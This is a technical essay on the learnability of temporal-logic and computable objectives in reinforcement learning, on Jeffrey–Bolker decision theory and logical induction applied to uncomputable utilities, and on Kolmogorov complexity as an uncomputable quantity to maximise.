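Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no algorithm can give such a guarantee for all safety goals. Their result is weaker because it shows only that some safety goal cannot be learned, while the theorem of Yang and colleagues covers each formula separately. But it makes the cause clear. Suppose an action is certain to keep the agent safe. If the probability of an accident rises from zero to one in a billion per step, an agent that repeats the action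 forever will almost certainly have an accident. The policy's value drops from 1 to 0, although no reasonable number of samples would reveal the change. Alur and colleagues call a goal robust if the best policy for a slightly wrong model is still nearly optimal in the true environment, which holds for discounted reward but not for safety.

### An experiment with fifteen algorithms

Several groups had published algorithms for learning LTL goals, and Yang and colleagues measured how many samples these algorithms need. They tested 15 algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). For "eventually reach h", they used five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. They repeated each setting until their estimate of the chance of learning a 0.1-optimal policy had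 a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

For each p, this chance rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. The smaller p was, the more samples an algorithm needed to reach a chance of 0.9. A second test, on a grid where moves often fail and some squares trap the agent for good, gave similar results.

Yang and colleagues describe the growth in the number of samples as exponential. It is exponential in the number of zeros in p, since they lowered p by a constant factor each time, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. The theorem already covers every possible algorithm, and the experiment confirms that methods people actually use slow down as predicted. A user who does not know p cannot tell which of the curves applies, and so does not know when to stop.

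### From a computable goal to a learning algorithm

The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues goes beyond LTL and proves that every computable objective is learnable. The proof builds the algorithm in these steps:

1. Choose a tolerance, for example a third of the final target ε, and compute a horizon H for it.
2. Replace the objective with one that reads only the first H steps. To score a prefix, imagine that the agent then repeats one fixed state and action forever, and compute the original objective for that history to within the tolerance.
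3. Treat each prefix as a state in its own right. The agent gets no reward before step H, and at step H it gets the score of the prefix it has reached.
4. Run a known algorithm for problems with a deadline of H steps. Yang and colleagues use one called ORLC, which Christoph Dann and colleagues published in 2019.

Step 3 is necessary because the score can depend on the whole prefix, while standard algorithms require a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also makes the general method impractical, because the number of prefixes grows exponentially with H. The 2021 definition of learnability required the number of samples to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the environment. The 2023 definition requires only some bound that does not depend on the transition probabilities. The negative result for LTL still holds under the 2023 definition, because no such bound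 exists for a goal that is not finitary.

Any continuous objective is learnable if we count only samples and let the learner consult an oracle for the objective's value. The halting quiz from the first section is learnable in this sense, although no program could score it.

The theorem also covers objectives that nobody had previously shown to be learnable. One is geometric LTL, which Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each "always" or "eventually" in a formula expires at every step with some fixed probability, and once all the operators expire at the same step, nothing later matters. For a formula with one operator that expires with probability 0.01, a horizon of 459 steps is enough for an error of 0.01. Two such operators expire together with a probability of only 0.0001 per step, so the proof gives a horizon of 46,050 steps.

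Computability is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of an objective that is 0 on the single history abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 on every other history. It is discontinuous at that history, because a change arbitrarily late raises the value from 0 to 1. They say that all policies are equally good, since a system with finitely many states cannot keep producing longer runs, but this is true only of policies with finite memory. If the agent controls the letters, a policy that counts without limit can produce that history and score 0. The objective is still learnable, because the learner can output any policy without memory and be certain of scoring 1. An LTL goal, however, is learnable exactly when it is continuous.

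### Discounted surrogates

A common way around the theorem is to learn a similar goal instead. The simplest substitute for "eventually reach the goal" gives a discounted reward on arrival. An agent might have two routes to the goal. On the slow route, it reaches the goal with probability 0.01 at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually. On the quick route, it arrives at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never arrives.

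With γ = 0.99 the slow route is worth about 0.50 and the quick one 0.9, so the agent takes the quick route and gives up a tenth of its chance of success. With γ = 0.999 the slow route is worth 0.91, and the agent correctly takes it. But if the slow route's chance per step were 0.001, its value would again be 0.50, and γ = 0.999 would be too low. We can make an environment like this for every discount factor. The agent can also give up almost all of its chance of success. With γ = 0.99 and a chance of one in a million per step, the slow route is worth 0.0001, so the agent prefers a quick route that works one time in a thousand.

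Alur and colleagues prove that every discounted reward scheme has this problem, even if its rewards depend on the whole past. For any such scheme, there are transition probabilities under which the policy that earns the most reward is not the best at reaching the goal. The scheme has to be fixed before the agent knows those probabilities, so the proof can choose ones that make the right route so slow that discounting outweighs its advantage.

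Published surrogates match the original goal in a limit. Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues proposed one in 2019 that handles all LTL goals. Their automaton accepts a history that visits certain states infinitely often. At each visit to one of these states, the modified environment has probability 1 − λ of ending the run and counting it as a success. A run with infinitely many visits ends in success almost surely. With λ = 0.99, however, a run that makes 100 visits and then no more has a 63 per cent chance of counting as a success. For each environment, a λ close enough to 1 gives the right policy, but how close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A surrogate by Alper Bozkurt and colleagues (2020), which uses two discount factors, has the same limitation.

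In 2021 Yang and colleagues conjectured that surrogates of this kind are learnable at any fixed setting, and in 2023 they proved it for the surrogate by Bozkurt and colleagues. The learned policy is therefore very likely to be nearly optimal for the discounted goal, but the proof gives no bound on how often it will satisfy the original formula. Raising the discount factor reduces this problem but makes learning slower and less stable, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

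### Knowing more, or promising less

We can keep the original goal if we know something about the environment. In the example with g, h and q, if we know that p is at least 0.001, 1,609 samples are enough for δ = 0.1.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) turns this idea into a general algorithm. The algorithm requires a measure of how long the environment takes to show its long-run behaviour, called the ε-recurrence time. A finite environment under a fixed policy eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps within which a run has visited every state of such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. When several policies are possible, it is the longest such time among the policies that use no memory.

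The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has enough samples of an action, it assumes that the action leads to certain success, which encourages exploration. It repeatedly computes the best policy for its current model and follows it for one recurrence time. When that policy no longer leads to any action with too few samples, the algorithm stops. With high probability, the result is 6ε-optimal, and the number of samples is polynomial in the recurrence time and the other parameters.

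If the recurrence time is unknown but every possible transition has probability at least p_min, Perez and colleagues bound the recurrence time by 2|S| log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|), where |S| is the number of states. This bound can be very loose. For the three-state example with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 18,000 steps, although the true recurrence time is about two dozen. For ten states with the same p_min and ε, it gives 6 × 10¹¹ steps. The bound also requires a value for p_min. An engineer may know the failure rate of a motor, but a lower bound on the probability of every possible event in an open environment is much harder to justify.

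A best-effort algorithm gives an error bound when it stops, rather than guaranteeing one in advance. Yang and colleagues cite one by Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger (2019) for goals of the "eventually" type. It runs for a given time and then returns a policy with an error bound, which may be as large as 1. In the three-state example, if the agent has seen no exit, the algorithm can only bound its chance of success between 0 and 1. This is still more informative than a guess that converges without any error bound, because the user learns when there is no evidence that the policy works. However, the algorithm also relies on an assumption, since according to Perez and colleagues it uses the smallest positive transition probability.

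### Average reward

Discounting fails because late rewards count for less. A natural alternative is the long-run average reward per step, but this average may not exist. Suppose the rewards come in alternating blocks of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the last: 1, then 0 0, then 1 1 1 1, then eight zeros. The running average is 1/3 after 3 steps, 5/7 after 7, 1/3 after 15 and 21/31 after 31. It keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it has no limit.

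Alur and colleagues deal with this by using the lower limit, the lowest value that the running average keeps approaching, which is 1/3 here. They also take the expected value before the limit. Suppose an agent flips a coin at the start and produces either this sequence or the same sequence with ones and zeros swapped. The lower limit is 1/3 on each history, but the expected running average is exactly 1/2 at every step, so the policy scores 1/2. Average reward defined in this way is therefore not always the expected value of a utility function on histories. The two agree in a finite environment if the policy has finite memory, because the running average then converges with probability 1. Producing the doubling blocks requires memory that grows without limit.

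As a function on histories, the long-run average is further from continuous than the button goal. Once the button is pressed, the utility of the button goal is fixed, but any prefix can still lead to a long-run average of 0 or 1. The argument about visiting the goal infinitely often applies here too, so no sequence of guesses based on prefixes converges to the correct value on every history.

Even so, average reward is a better substitute for temporal goals than discounted reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates every ω-regular goal into average reward without changing which policies are best, which settles a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The ω-regular goals are those that a finite automaton can recognise on infinite histories, and they include all LTL goals.

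The rewards in this translation must depend on past moves as well as the current one. For example, suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits once and then stays parked forever gets the same average reward as one that never leaves its parking place. A reward machine, a small automaton that issues rewards, can count the visits and give a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one.

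For a general goal and an unknown environment, the machine also records every transition the agent has seen. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent keeps to a loop of states that satisfies the goal according to the record. If the agent leaves the loop, it gets no reward until it discovers a new transition. If the record lacks a rare transition, the agent will almost surely encounter it eventually. The machine can be exponentially large, but the translation also preserves near-optimality, in that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best chance of satisfying the goal. No discounted surrogate can guarantee this for every environment.

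The same paper shows how an agent can learn to maximize average reward in the limit. In round k, the agent solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within an error of 1/k, allowing a failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail. In a finite environment, a policy that is nearly optimal for a discount factor close enough to 1 is exactly optimal for average reward. Therefore, from some round on, every policy the agent outputs is optimal, and the same holds for every LTL goal through the translation. This answers another open question from Alur and colleagues. The agent gets no signal when it reaches that round, and the 2021 theorem implies that no algorithm could give one in every environment.

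Kazemi and colleagues obtain convergence for an agent that runs continuously and is never reset to its starting state. They consider absolute liveness goals, which no finite prefix can violate, such as visiting a charging station infinitely often. They also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state under some policy, which excludes traps like h and q. The highest probability of satisfying such a goal under any policy is then either 0 or 1. In their experiments, the average-reward method did better in this setting than discounting-based methods, some of which failed to find the optimal policy.

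*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal sample bounds for recurrence goals with a constraint, assuming that the learner can sample any state and action directly. It leaves the extension to all ω-regular goals for later work. Recurrence goals are not finitary, so any such bound has to depend on some property of the environment besides its size.

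## A payoff that depends on whether a program halts

Average-reward learners can find a good policy without working out whether a whole history satisfies the goal. In Demski's proposal in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the agent similarly needs only expectations, which are estimates of how good things will be if some statement is true. This works well for some beliefs about the button, but when the press depends on whether a program halts, the expectations can be uncomputable too.

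### Values for propositions

Demski takes the framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who set it out in *The Logic of Decision*, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied its main theorem. Jeffrey used a single collection of propositions, as the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains, whereas Leonard Savage's earlier theory of 1954 separates acts, states of the world and consequences. Jeffrey's collection includes "it rains", "I press the button today" and "a press comes some day", and the agent can combine these propositions with "and", "or" and "not". Each proposition E has a probability P(E) and a desirability U(E), which is how good the agent would consider the news that E is true.

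Desirabilities have to average correctly. If a second proposition A divides E into two parts, then

U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E).

A proposition's probability times its desirability equals the sum of the same product over its parts. If we have a utility function on histories, we can take the desirability of E to be the expected utility given E, and the rule holds. But the rule doesn't refer to histories, and the framework doesn't need them. A history would be a proposition specific enough to decide all the others, whereas Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition can be divided further.

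Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, starts from a ranking of propositions and states when some probability and desirability lie behind it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* lists three axioms for the ranking:

- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" ranks between them.
- Impartiality: take two equally good propositions, and join each to a third that is better or worse. If the results rank equally, the first two must be equally probable, so they must also tie when joined to any other third proposition.
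- Continuity: if a sequence of propositions closes in on a limit, their places in the ranking must close in on the limit's place.

According to *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, averaging alone gives too little structure, but adding impartiality yields a desirability and a probability.

Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that the ranking does not fix the probabilities. Suppose one agent gives probability 0.1 to the button never being pressed. A second agent starts from the same probabilities but multiplies each way of never pressing by 0.1 and each way of pressing by 1.1, so it gives "never" a probability of only 0.01. Both agents value a press at 10 and no press at −10, so both rank propositions by how likely a press is given each one. The rescaling leaves that order unchanged, although the first agent expects a utility of 8 and the second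 9.8.

### Revising the value of an unpressed button

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.1 to "never" and 0.9 × 2⁻ᵗ to a first press on day t. (Demski's example starts with one half for "never".) After n days without a press, the remaining possibilities have total probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of "never" is then 0.1 divided by that total, and the expected utility is 10 minus 20 times this probability.

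| Days without a press | Chance of never | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −9.8 |

These values satisfy the averaging rule. For example, after three days without a press, the probability of a press on day 4 is about 0.265. A press gives a utility of 10, while another day without one lowers the expected utility to −2.8. The weighted average of the two is 0.6, as in the table.

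The table describes an agent that can only watch. An agent that controls the button would never reach the second row, because "I press today" is an ordinary proposition with a desirability of 10, while "I do not press today" has a desirability of 6.4 on the first day. The agent would therefore press at once.

No program can compute the utility function here, but the expectations take one line of arithmetic because late presses are unlikely. A program that treated every press after day n as if it never happened would misjudge the initial expected utility by 18 × 2⁻ⁿ, which is below 0.01 from day 11. More generally, suppose a program can calculate the probability of a first press on each day. It can then calculate the probability that a press ever happens if and only if it can find, for each ε > 0, a date after which the remaining chance of a first press is below ε. The agent therefore still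 needs a horizon, but that horizon can leave out histories whose total probability is small.

The arithmetic also assumes countable additivity, which means that the chance of a press on some day is the sum of the chances for day 1, day 2 and so on. Demski would not require this, because an agent cannot enforce it by adjusting finitely many beliefs. Without it, an agent can keep expecting a press however many days pass without one. Suppose it gives probability 0.1 to "never", 0.1 × 2⁻ᵗ to a press on each day t, and 0.9 to a press on some day. The separate days account for only 0.1 of that 0.9, and the other 0.8 is not assigned to any particular day. After ten days without a press, this agent's expected utility is still 7.8, and it hardly falls after that. These beliefs obey the averaging rule, but Bolker's continuity axiom excludes them.

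### When a random program chooses the day

In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expectations that matter are computable. Kosoy's counterexample changes only the agent's beliefs about when the press comes. At the beginning of time, coin tosses pick a random self-delimiting program, as in the universal prior. The press comes on day n if the program halts after n steps, and never comes if the program runs forever.

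The distribution over histories is computable. The machine can read at most n bits of a program in n steps, so we can compute the probability of halting at step n by running the machine on all 2ⁿ strings of n bits and counting those that make it halt at that step. Simulating one random history up to a given day is easier, since it only requires tossing coins to choose a program and running it.

The probability that a press ever comes, however, is the probability that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant and usually written Ω. It is the sum of 2^−ℓ over all halting programs, where ℓ is a program's length. As with the universal prior, one can approach Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ for each one that halts, but one can't tell from the total how much remains to be added.

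No program can do better, because the digits of Ω could be used to solve the halting problem. Given the first n binary digits, we can run all programs in parallel until the total reaches the number those digits represent. The total is then less than 2⁻ⁿ below Ω. Any program of length n or less that halted later would add at least 2⁻ⁿ, so none of the programs of that length still running will ever halt.

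The expected utility remains uncomputable after any number of days without a press. A program can calculate S, the chance that the press comes within the first n days. After n days without a press, the chance that one is still to come is (Ω − S)/(1 − S). A program that computed this number could use it and S to compute Ω, which no program can do.

This affects choices as well as estimates. Suppose the agent can trade the gamble, which is worth 20Ω − 10, for a guaranteed utility of x. For any single x, some program gives the right answer. But a program that chose correctly for every fraction x could be used to compute Ω by repeatedly halving the range in which it lies, so no such program exists. An agent willing to lose up to 0.01 needs only the first eleven binary digits of Ω, since 20 × 2⁻¹¹ is just under 0.01. As with the halting quiz, a good enough table exists for each error bound, but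 there is no general method for finding it.

Kosoy also complains, more broadly, that the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms specify how desirabilities must fit together but not what language the propositions are in or how observations should change their values. Kosoy thinks that Demski expects logical induction to fill both gaps, and that nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Prices on sentences

Logical induction is a method for reasoning about facts that follow from what one already knows but take time to work out, such as whether a given program halts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes it as a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price, between 0 and 1, serves as the sentence's probability, and a program publishes new prices every day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem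 prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling based on the prices so far. It must compute the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some power of n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to sentences that the sentences proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits the market.

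Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day t, every share would then be worth a dollar. The trader would gain 50 cents a day from then on, having risked at most t/2 dollars. A trader cannot exploit a logical inductor's prices in this way.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. Their algorithm lists all the permitted traders and lets one more into the market each day. It restricts each trader to various budgets so that none can lose an unlimited amount. It then adds up all the orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list, and searches for prices at which the combined orders would gain almost nothing, whatever turned out to be true.

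These prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Take the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If a trader could buy it at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, there would be no price at which the trader did neither. With continuous orders, there is such a price between those at which the trader buys and those at which it sells. The market can therefore price sentences about its own prices.

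An agent also needs estimates of quantities, such as its utility. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any quantity X between 0 and 1 that a formula defines, provided the axioms prove that exactly one number fits the formula, even if they don't prove which one. With precision k, the estimate of X is the average price of the k sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/k", …, "X > (k − 1)/k". If k = 4 and the prices are 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.6. On day n the market uses n sentences, so the precision improves over time. For the button, let X be 1 if it is ever pressed and 0 otherwise. The estimate of X then approaches the price of "a press comes some day", and the estimated utility is 20 times the estimate of X, minus 10.

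### Convergence, and what the prices converge to

The price of every sentence converges. If some price instead fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time. In the proof, the trader buys and sells gradually, to keep its orders continuous, and holds at most one share. Without that cap, it might buy more and more shares, putting ever more money at risk, and so not count as exploiting the market. Estimates of quantities also converge.

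The limiting prices are also coherent. They give theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0, and they obey the laws of probability on all other sentences. However, convergence guarantees little about the prices on any particular day. We can set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether they satisfy the definition.

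If neither a sentence nor its negation is provable, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. It cannot be 0, because a trader with one dollar could then buy one share when the price drops below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on forever, spending less than a dollar in total. Since no proof ever rules out the sentence, the possible value of these shares would grow without limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers this property desirable because a reasoner can easily accept a sentence later if it has kept the probability above 0, but might be unable to if it has assigned probability 0.

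The same property shows that no program can calculate how fast the prices converge. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. One could then decide whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If the sentence is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe programs, so no program can compute such a day for every sentence and every ε.

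Now let the press depend on one known program, and suppose that it comes if and only if the program halts:

| The program | True utility | Limit of the estimated utility |
|---|---|---|
| halts | 10 | 10 |
| never halts, and the axioms prove it | −10 | −10 |
| never halts, and the axioms do not prove it | −10 | strictly between −10 and 10 |

In the last row, the agent's estimate converges to the wrong number. The axioms also hold in number systems with extra, infinitely large elements, like those in the procrastination paradox. In some of these systems the program halts after an infinitely large number of steps, and the limiting prices give those systems some weight. The hopeful beliefs about the button had the same form, since they gave "some day" a probability of 0.9 but assigned most of that probability to no particular day.

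A much simpler method, which answers −10 until the program halts and 10 afterwards, also gets all three rows right. Logical induction reaches the right answers sooner, and its answers are more consistent with one another. If a fast procedure lists programs that all halt, the probability that logical induction assigns on day n to "the nth program halts" approaches 1, even if the programs run for far longer than n days. If the listed programs provably never halt, that probability approaches 0. The simple method answers −10 in both cases until a program halts.

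Despite these advantages, a logical inductor based on ZFC overestimates Ω in Kosoy's gamble even in the limit, whereas the cruder method of adding up halting programs from below converges to Ω. For any fraction x below Ω, ZFC can prove "Ω > x", because it is enough to run programs until the total passes x, so the prices of these sentences go to 1. But ZFC cannot prove upper bounds arbitrarily close to Ω. If it could, a program could list them to get a falling approximation, combine it with the rising one, and compute Ω, which is impossible. There is therefore a range just above Ω in which ZFC never refutes "Ω > x", and the prices there have positive limits. Since the inductor's estimate averages the prices over all x, it converges to a number strictly greater than Ω.

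### An agent that acts on the prices

With Demski's original button, any doubt about pressing later makes the agent press now, and logical induction guarantees this doubt if the theory is sound. If the agent never pressed, "the agent presses some day" would be false, so a sound theory could not prove it, and the probability that logical induction assigns it would converge to a value below 1. The agent would then press after all. Reflective oracles don't guarantee a press, because they can assign probability 1 to a press that never comes.

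The argument also applies when waiting brings a modest gain. Suppose pressing on day t is worth 10 − 10/t and never pressing is worth −10. If the agent's probability of never pressing stays at one per cent, waiting is worth at most 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so from day 51 pressing is worth more than waiting. The probability might be much smaller than one per cent, so nobody can say in advance when the agent will press, but it cannot wait for ever.

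The agent can wait forever if the gain from waiting does not shrink. Suppose pressing is worth 5 until a certain program halts and 10 from then on, while never pressing is still worth −10. The program never halts, but the agent's theory cannot prove this, and the probability the agent assigns to "the program halts" settles at 0.8. The agent then estimates that waiting to press until the program halts is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. This is more than 5, so it waits, and it makes the same calculation every day. Setting a deadline would ensure that it presses, but the agent estimates that this is worth less than waiting with no deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability assigned to "the program halts within the next million steps" goes to 0 in a case like this, so waiting a million steps and then pressing is worth only about 5. The agent never presses and gets −10, because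 it expects the program to halt eventually but not by any date it could name.

This is the endless delay that Demski concedes. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* compares the agent's belief that it will stop procrastinating with a belief in those extra, infinitely large numbers. Both beliefs are false of the ordinary numbers, but neither leads to a contradiction. Even an agent that has examined its own decision-making as well as it can may be wrong about it.

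In these examples, the agent can work out the value of pressing from the rules of the game. In general, it would have to estimate what would happen if it pressed today, and on a day when it does not press, its theory will eventually refute "I press today". The market's prices are not guaranteed to be sensible when they are conditional on a sentence that is about to be refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among their open problems and note that others consider it central to designing decision procedures. A second open problem is that their algorithm cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Even if the agent's payoff depends on a single program, the market still divides its computation among all the traders on the list. They describe the algorithm as impractically slow and say that it is not a decision-making algorithm.

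### Choosing without evaluating utility

Several people who discussed Demski's essay thought it was a mistake to require a computable utility function, since people often choose well without calculating total utility. One gave the example of a general who cannot calculate the chance of winning a war but can tell that some actions improve it. Someone running a company likewise weighs an action's cost against the money it brings in, without estimating all its later effects on profit.

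Suppose that in Kosoy's gamble the random program decides about the press regardless of what the agent does, and the agent also picks a prize worth 1 or 2. Its expected utility is 20Ω − 9 with the smaller prize and 20Ω − 8 with the larger. The agent cannot compute either value, but it can compute the difference because Ω cancels, so it takes the larger prize. Ω did not cancel when the agent had to choose between the gamble and a certain payment, and no program could choose correctly in every case.

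Demski thinks defenders of computable utility could accept everything about the general and still reply that an agent has to be able to compute its utility at some point, or it would have nothing to learn from. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo also rely on quick judgements of a position, but they learn these judgements from finished games, which they can score exactly. Another commenter suggested that a goal may only need to be decidable in practice. Even if no program can tell who won in every imaginable war, an agent can leave the strange cases out of its expected utility if they are improbable enough. The button calculation left out late presses in this way. An agent can't do this with Kosoy's random program, since no computable date makes the remaining chance of halting small enough to ignore.

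A third proposal was to define utility on two possibilities, "pressed" and "never pressed", which makes it trivial to compute. Demski answers, as for the extra symbol at the start of each history, that the agent could never observe it. The commenter accepts that all the difficulty then moves into the probabilities. That is harmless in the example with 0.9 × 2⁻ᵗ, but in Kosoy's example the probability of "pressed" is Ω, which is uncomputable.

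Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions and finds discontinuous ones strange and poorly motivated, partly because they may leave an agent with no optimal policy. Demski replies that a theory of rational preference should cover as many coherent preferences as possible, so that it doesn't rule out any that people actually have. Demski admits to having done nothing yet to test whether this breadth helps in proving that agents learn well. Where no policy is optimal, Demski would try to limit the agent's total loss. Logical induction has a similar limit for beliefs, since any trader whose losses are limited can make only a finite total profit from the market's mistakes. Demski expects such a limit to be harder to obtain for utility.

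## The length of the shortest program as a quantity to maximize

The button goals are hard to score because no prefix settles them. A goal about a finite string avoids this problem, since a judge can read the whole string, but its utility can still be uncomputable. Suppose an agent has to print a string of a million bits, and its utility is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A string with no pattern has a complexity of about a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

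The complexity of a string depends on the programming language, but usually only up to a constant. An interpreter for one language, written in another, lets programs in the first run in the second at a fixed extra cost in bits. This requires a language that can hold other programs without stretching them. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a universal machine that runs a program only if its text appears twice in a row, and this machine doubles every complexity. (Requiring programs to be self-delimiting, as the universal prior does, adds only a few dozen bits for a string of a million.)

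### A ceiling without an error bar

We can estimate the complexity of a string x by starting with the length of a program that contains x and prints it. At stage t, we run every program up to that length for t steps, and lower the estimate to the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted. The estimate never rises. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) points out that it reaches the exact value at some finite stage, because it is always a whole number. Complexity is therefore upper semicomputable. But as with the halting quiz, we cannot tell when the estimate has become exact.

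For strings of one fixed length, there is a stage at which all the estimates are exact, because there are only finitely many such strings. No program can calculate this stage from the length, and no single stage works for all lengths. Vitányi shows that, for any given margin, the estimates at every stage are too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

Lower bounds are much harder to get. The proof of this adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell attributed to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian, about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". The phrase has only 57 letters, yet it seems to define that integer.

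A program that lists only true statements of the form "string x has complexity at least m" cannot do so for arbitrarily large m. If it could, we could write a second program that contains a number m, searches the list for a string with a listed complexity of at least m, and prints it. Suppose everything in the second program except m takes 1,000 bits. For m = 2,000, which has 11 binary digits, the whole program is 1,011 bits long. The string it prints therefore has complexity at most 1,011, and the statement that its complexity is at least 2,000 is false. The same contradiction arises for every m above 1,010, so the list cannot include any m larger than 1,010.

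A search through all the proofs in a formal theory is a program of this kind. Gregory Chaitin concluded in the early 1970s that a theory whose theorems are all true cannot prove that any string is much more complex than the theory itself. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes this as a striking version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Almost all strings of a million bits have a complexity close to a million, but a theory with a short description cannot prove this about any particular one.

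The complexity of a million-bit string is a number with only about 20 binary digits. But Vitányi reports that for some strings of every length, a program that already has the string still needs almost all of those digits as extra input to compute the complexity. Vitányi also cites a theorem by Bauwens and colleagues (2013) about finding short programs. A program can take any string x and compute a list that contains a nearly shortest program for x, with a size proportional to the square of x's length, but it can't always pick the right entry from the list.

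An ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original. This bound can be far too high. The decimal digits of pi show no statistical pattern, so a compressor that relies on digit frequencies needs about log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits per digit, which comes to about 415,000 bytes for a million digits. A program of a few hundred bytes can calculate the same digits from a formula. The compressed file is about a thousand times longer than that program, and inspecting the file would not reveal this.

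Vitányi defends using compressors on natural data by assuming that such data contain no hidden constructions like pi, only regularities that a good compressor finds. Peter Bloem and colleagues made a related idea precise in 2014 by showing that, if the data come from a known class of models, one can compute an approximation of the shortest program's length whose chance of being wrong by more than k bits shrinks exponentially with k. Both defences depend on where the data come from, and they fail when a program selects the string.

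### Asking a program for a string without a pattern

Suppose a compressor scores the agent's million-bit string by its compressed length, with a maximum score of a million. Averaged over all million-bit strings, this score exceeds the true complexity by less than 2 bits. There are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one million-bit string in 2^20 has a complexity below 999,980. More generally, *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that a share of at least 1 − 2^−c of all n-bit strings has complexity n − c or more. Adding up these bounds for every c shows that the average complexity is above 999,998, while the score is never more than a million.

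For large n, a deterministic program that takes n and prints n bits cannot come close to the maximum complexity. The program and n together describe the output, so the output's complexity is at most about log₂ n plus the length of the program. If the program is 10,000 bits long, its million-bit output has a complexity of at most about 10,020. This limit holds even if the program scores all 2ⁿ strings and prints the best one.

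| How the agent picks the bits | Compressor's score | True complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits of pi | about 1,000,000 | a few thousand at most |
| Pseudo-random generator with a 256-bit seed | about 1,000,000 | a few thousand at most |
| Exhaustive search for the top score, by a 10,000-bit program | 1,000,000 | about 10,020 at most |
| Coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | at least 999,980, barring a chance of one in a million |

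In the example where the ticket is worth 0.5 at step 1, the approximation was wrong about one late step, and maximising it led the agent to that step. A compressor used to approximate the length of the shortest program can be wrong about any string that looks patternless even though a short program prints it. A program that never uses the compressor will print such a string too, so the problem does not come from optimising the score too hard.

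Improving the compressor doesn't help much either. Suppose the judge uses the falling estimates and stops at stage t. The string length n and the stage t determine which string has the highest estimate, so that string's complexity is at most slightly more than the sum of the complexities of n and t. Once the estimates for million-bit strings are exact, the string with the highest estimate has a complexity of at least a million, so every t from then on must have a complexity close to a million. The estimates therefore become exact only after a number of steps larger than any number that a program much shorter than a million bits can print, and even a very short program can print a tower of exponentials thousands of levels high.

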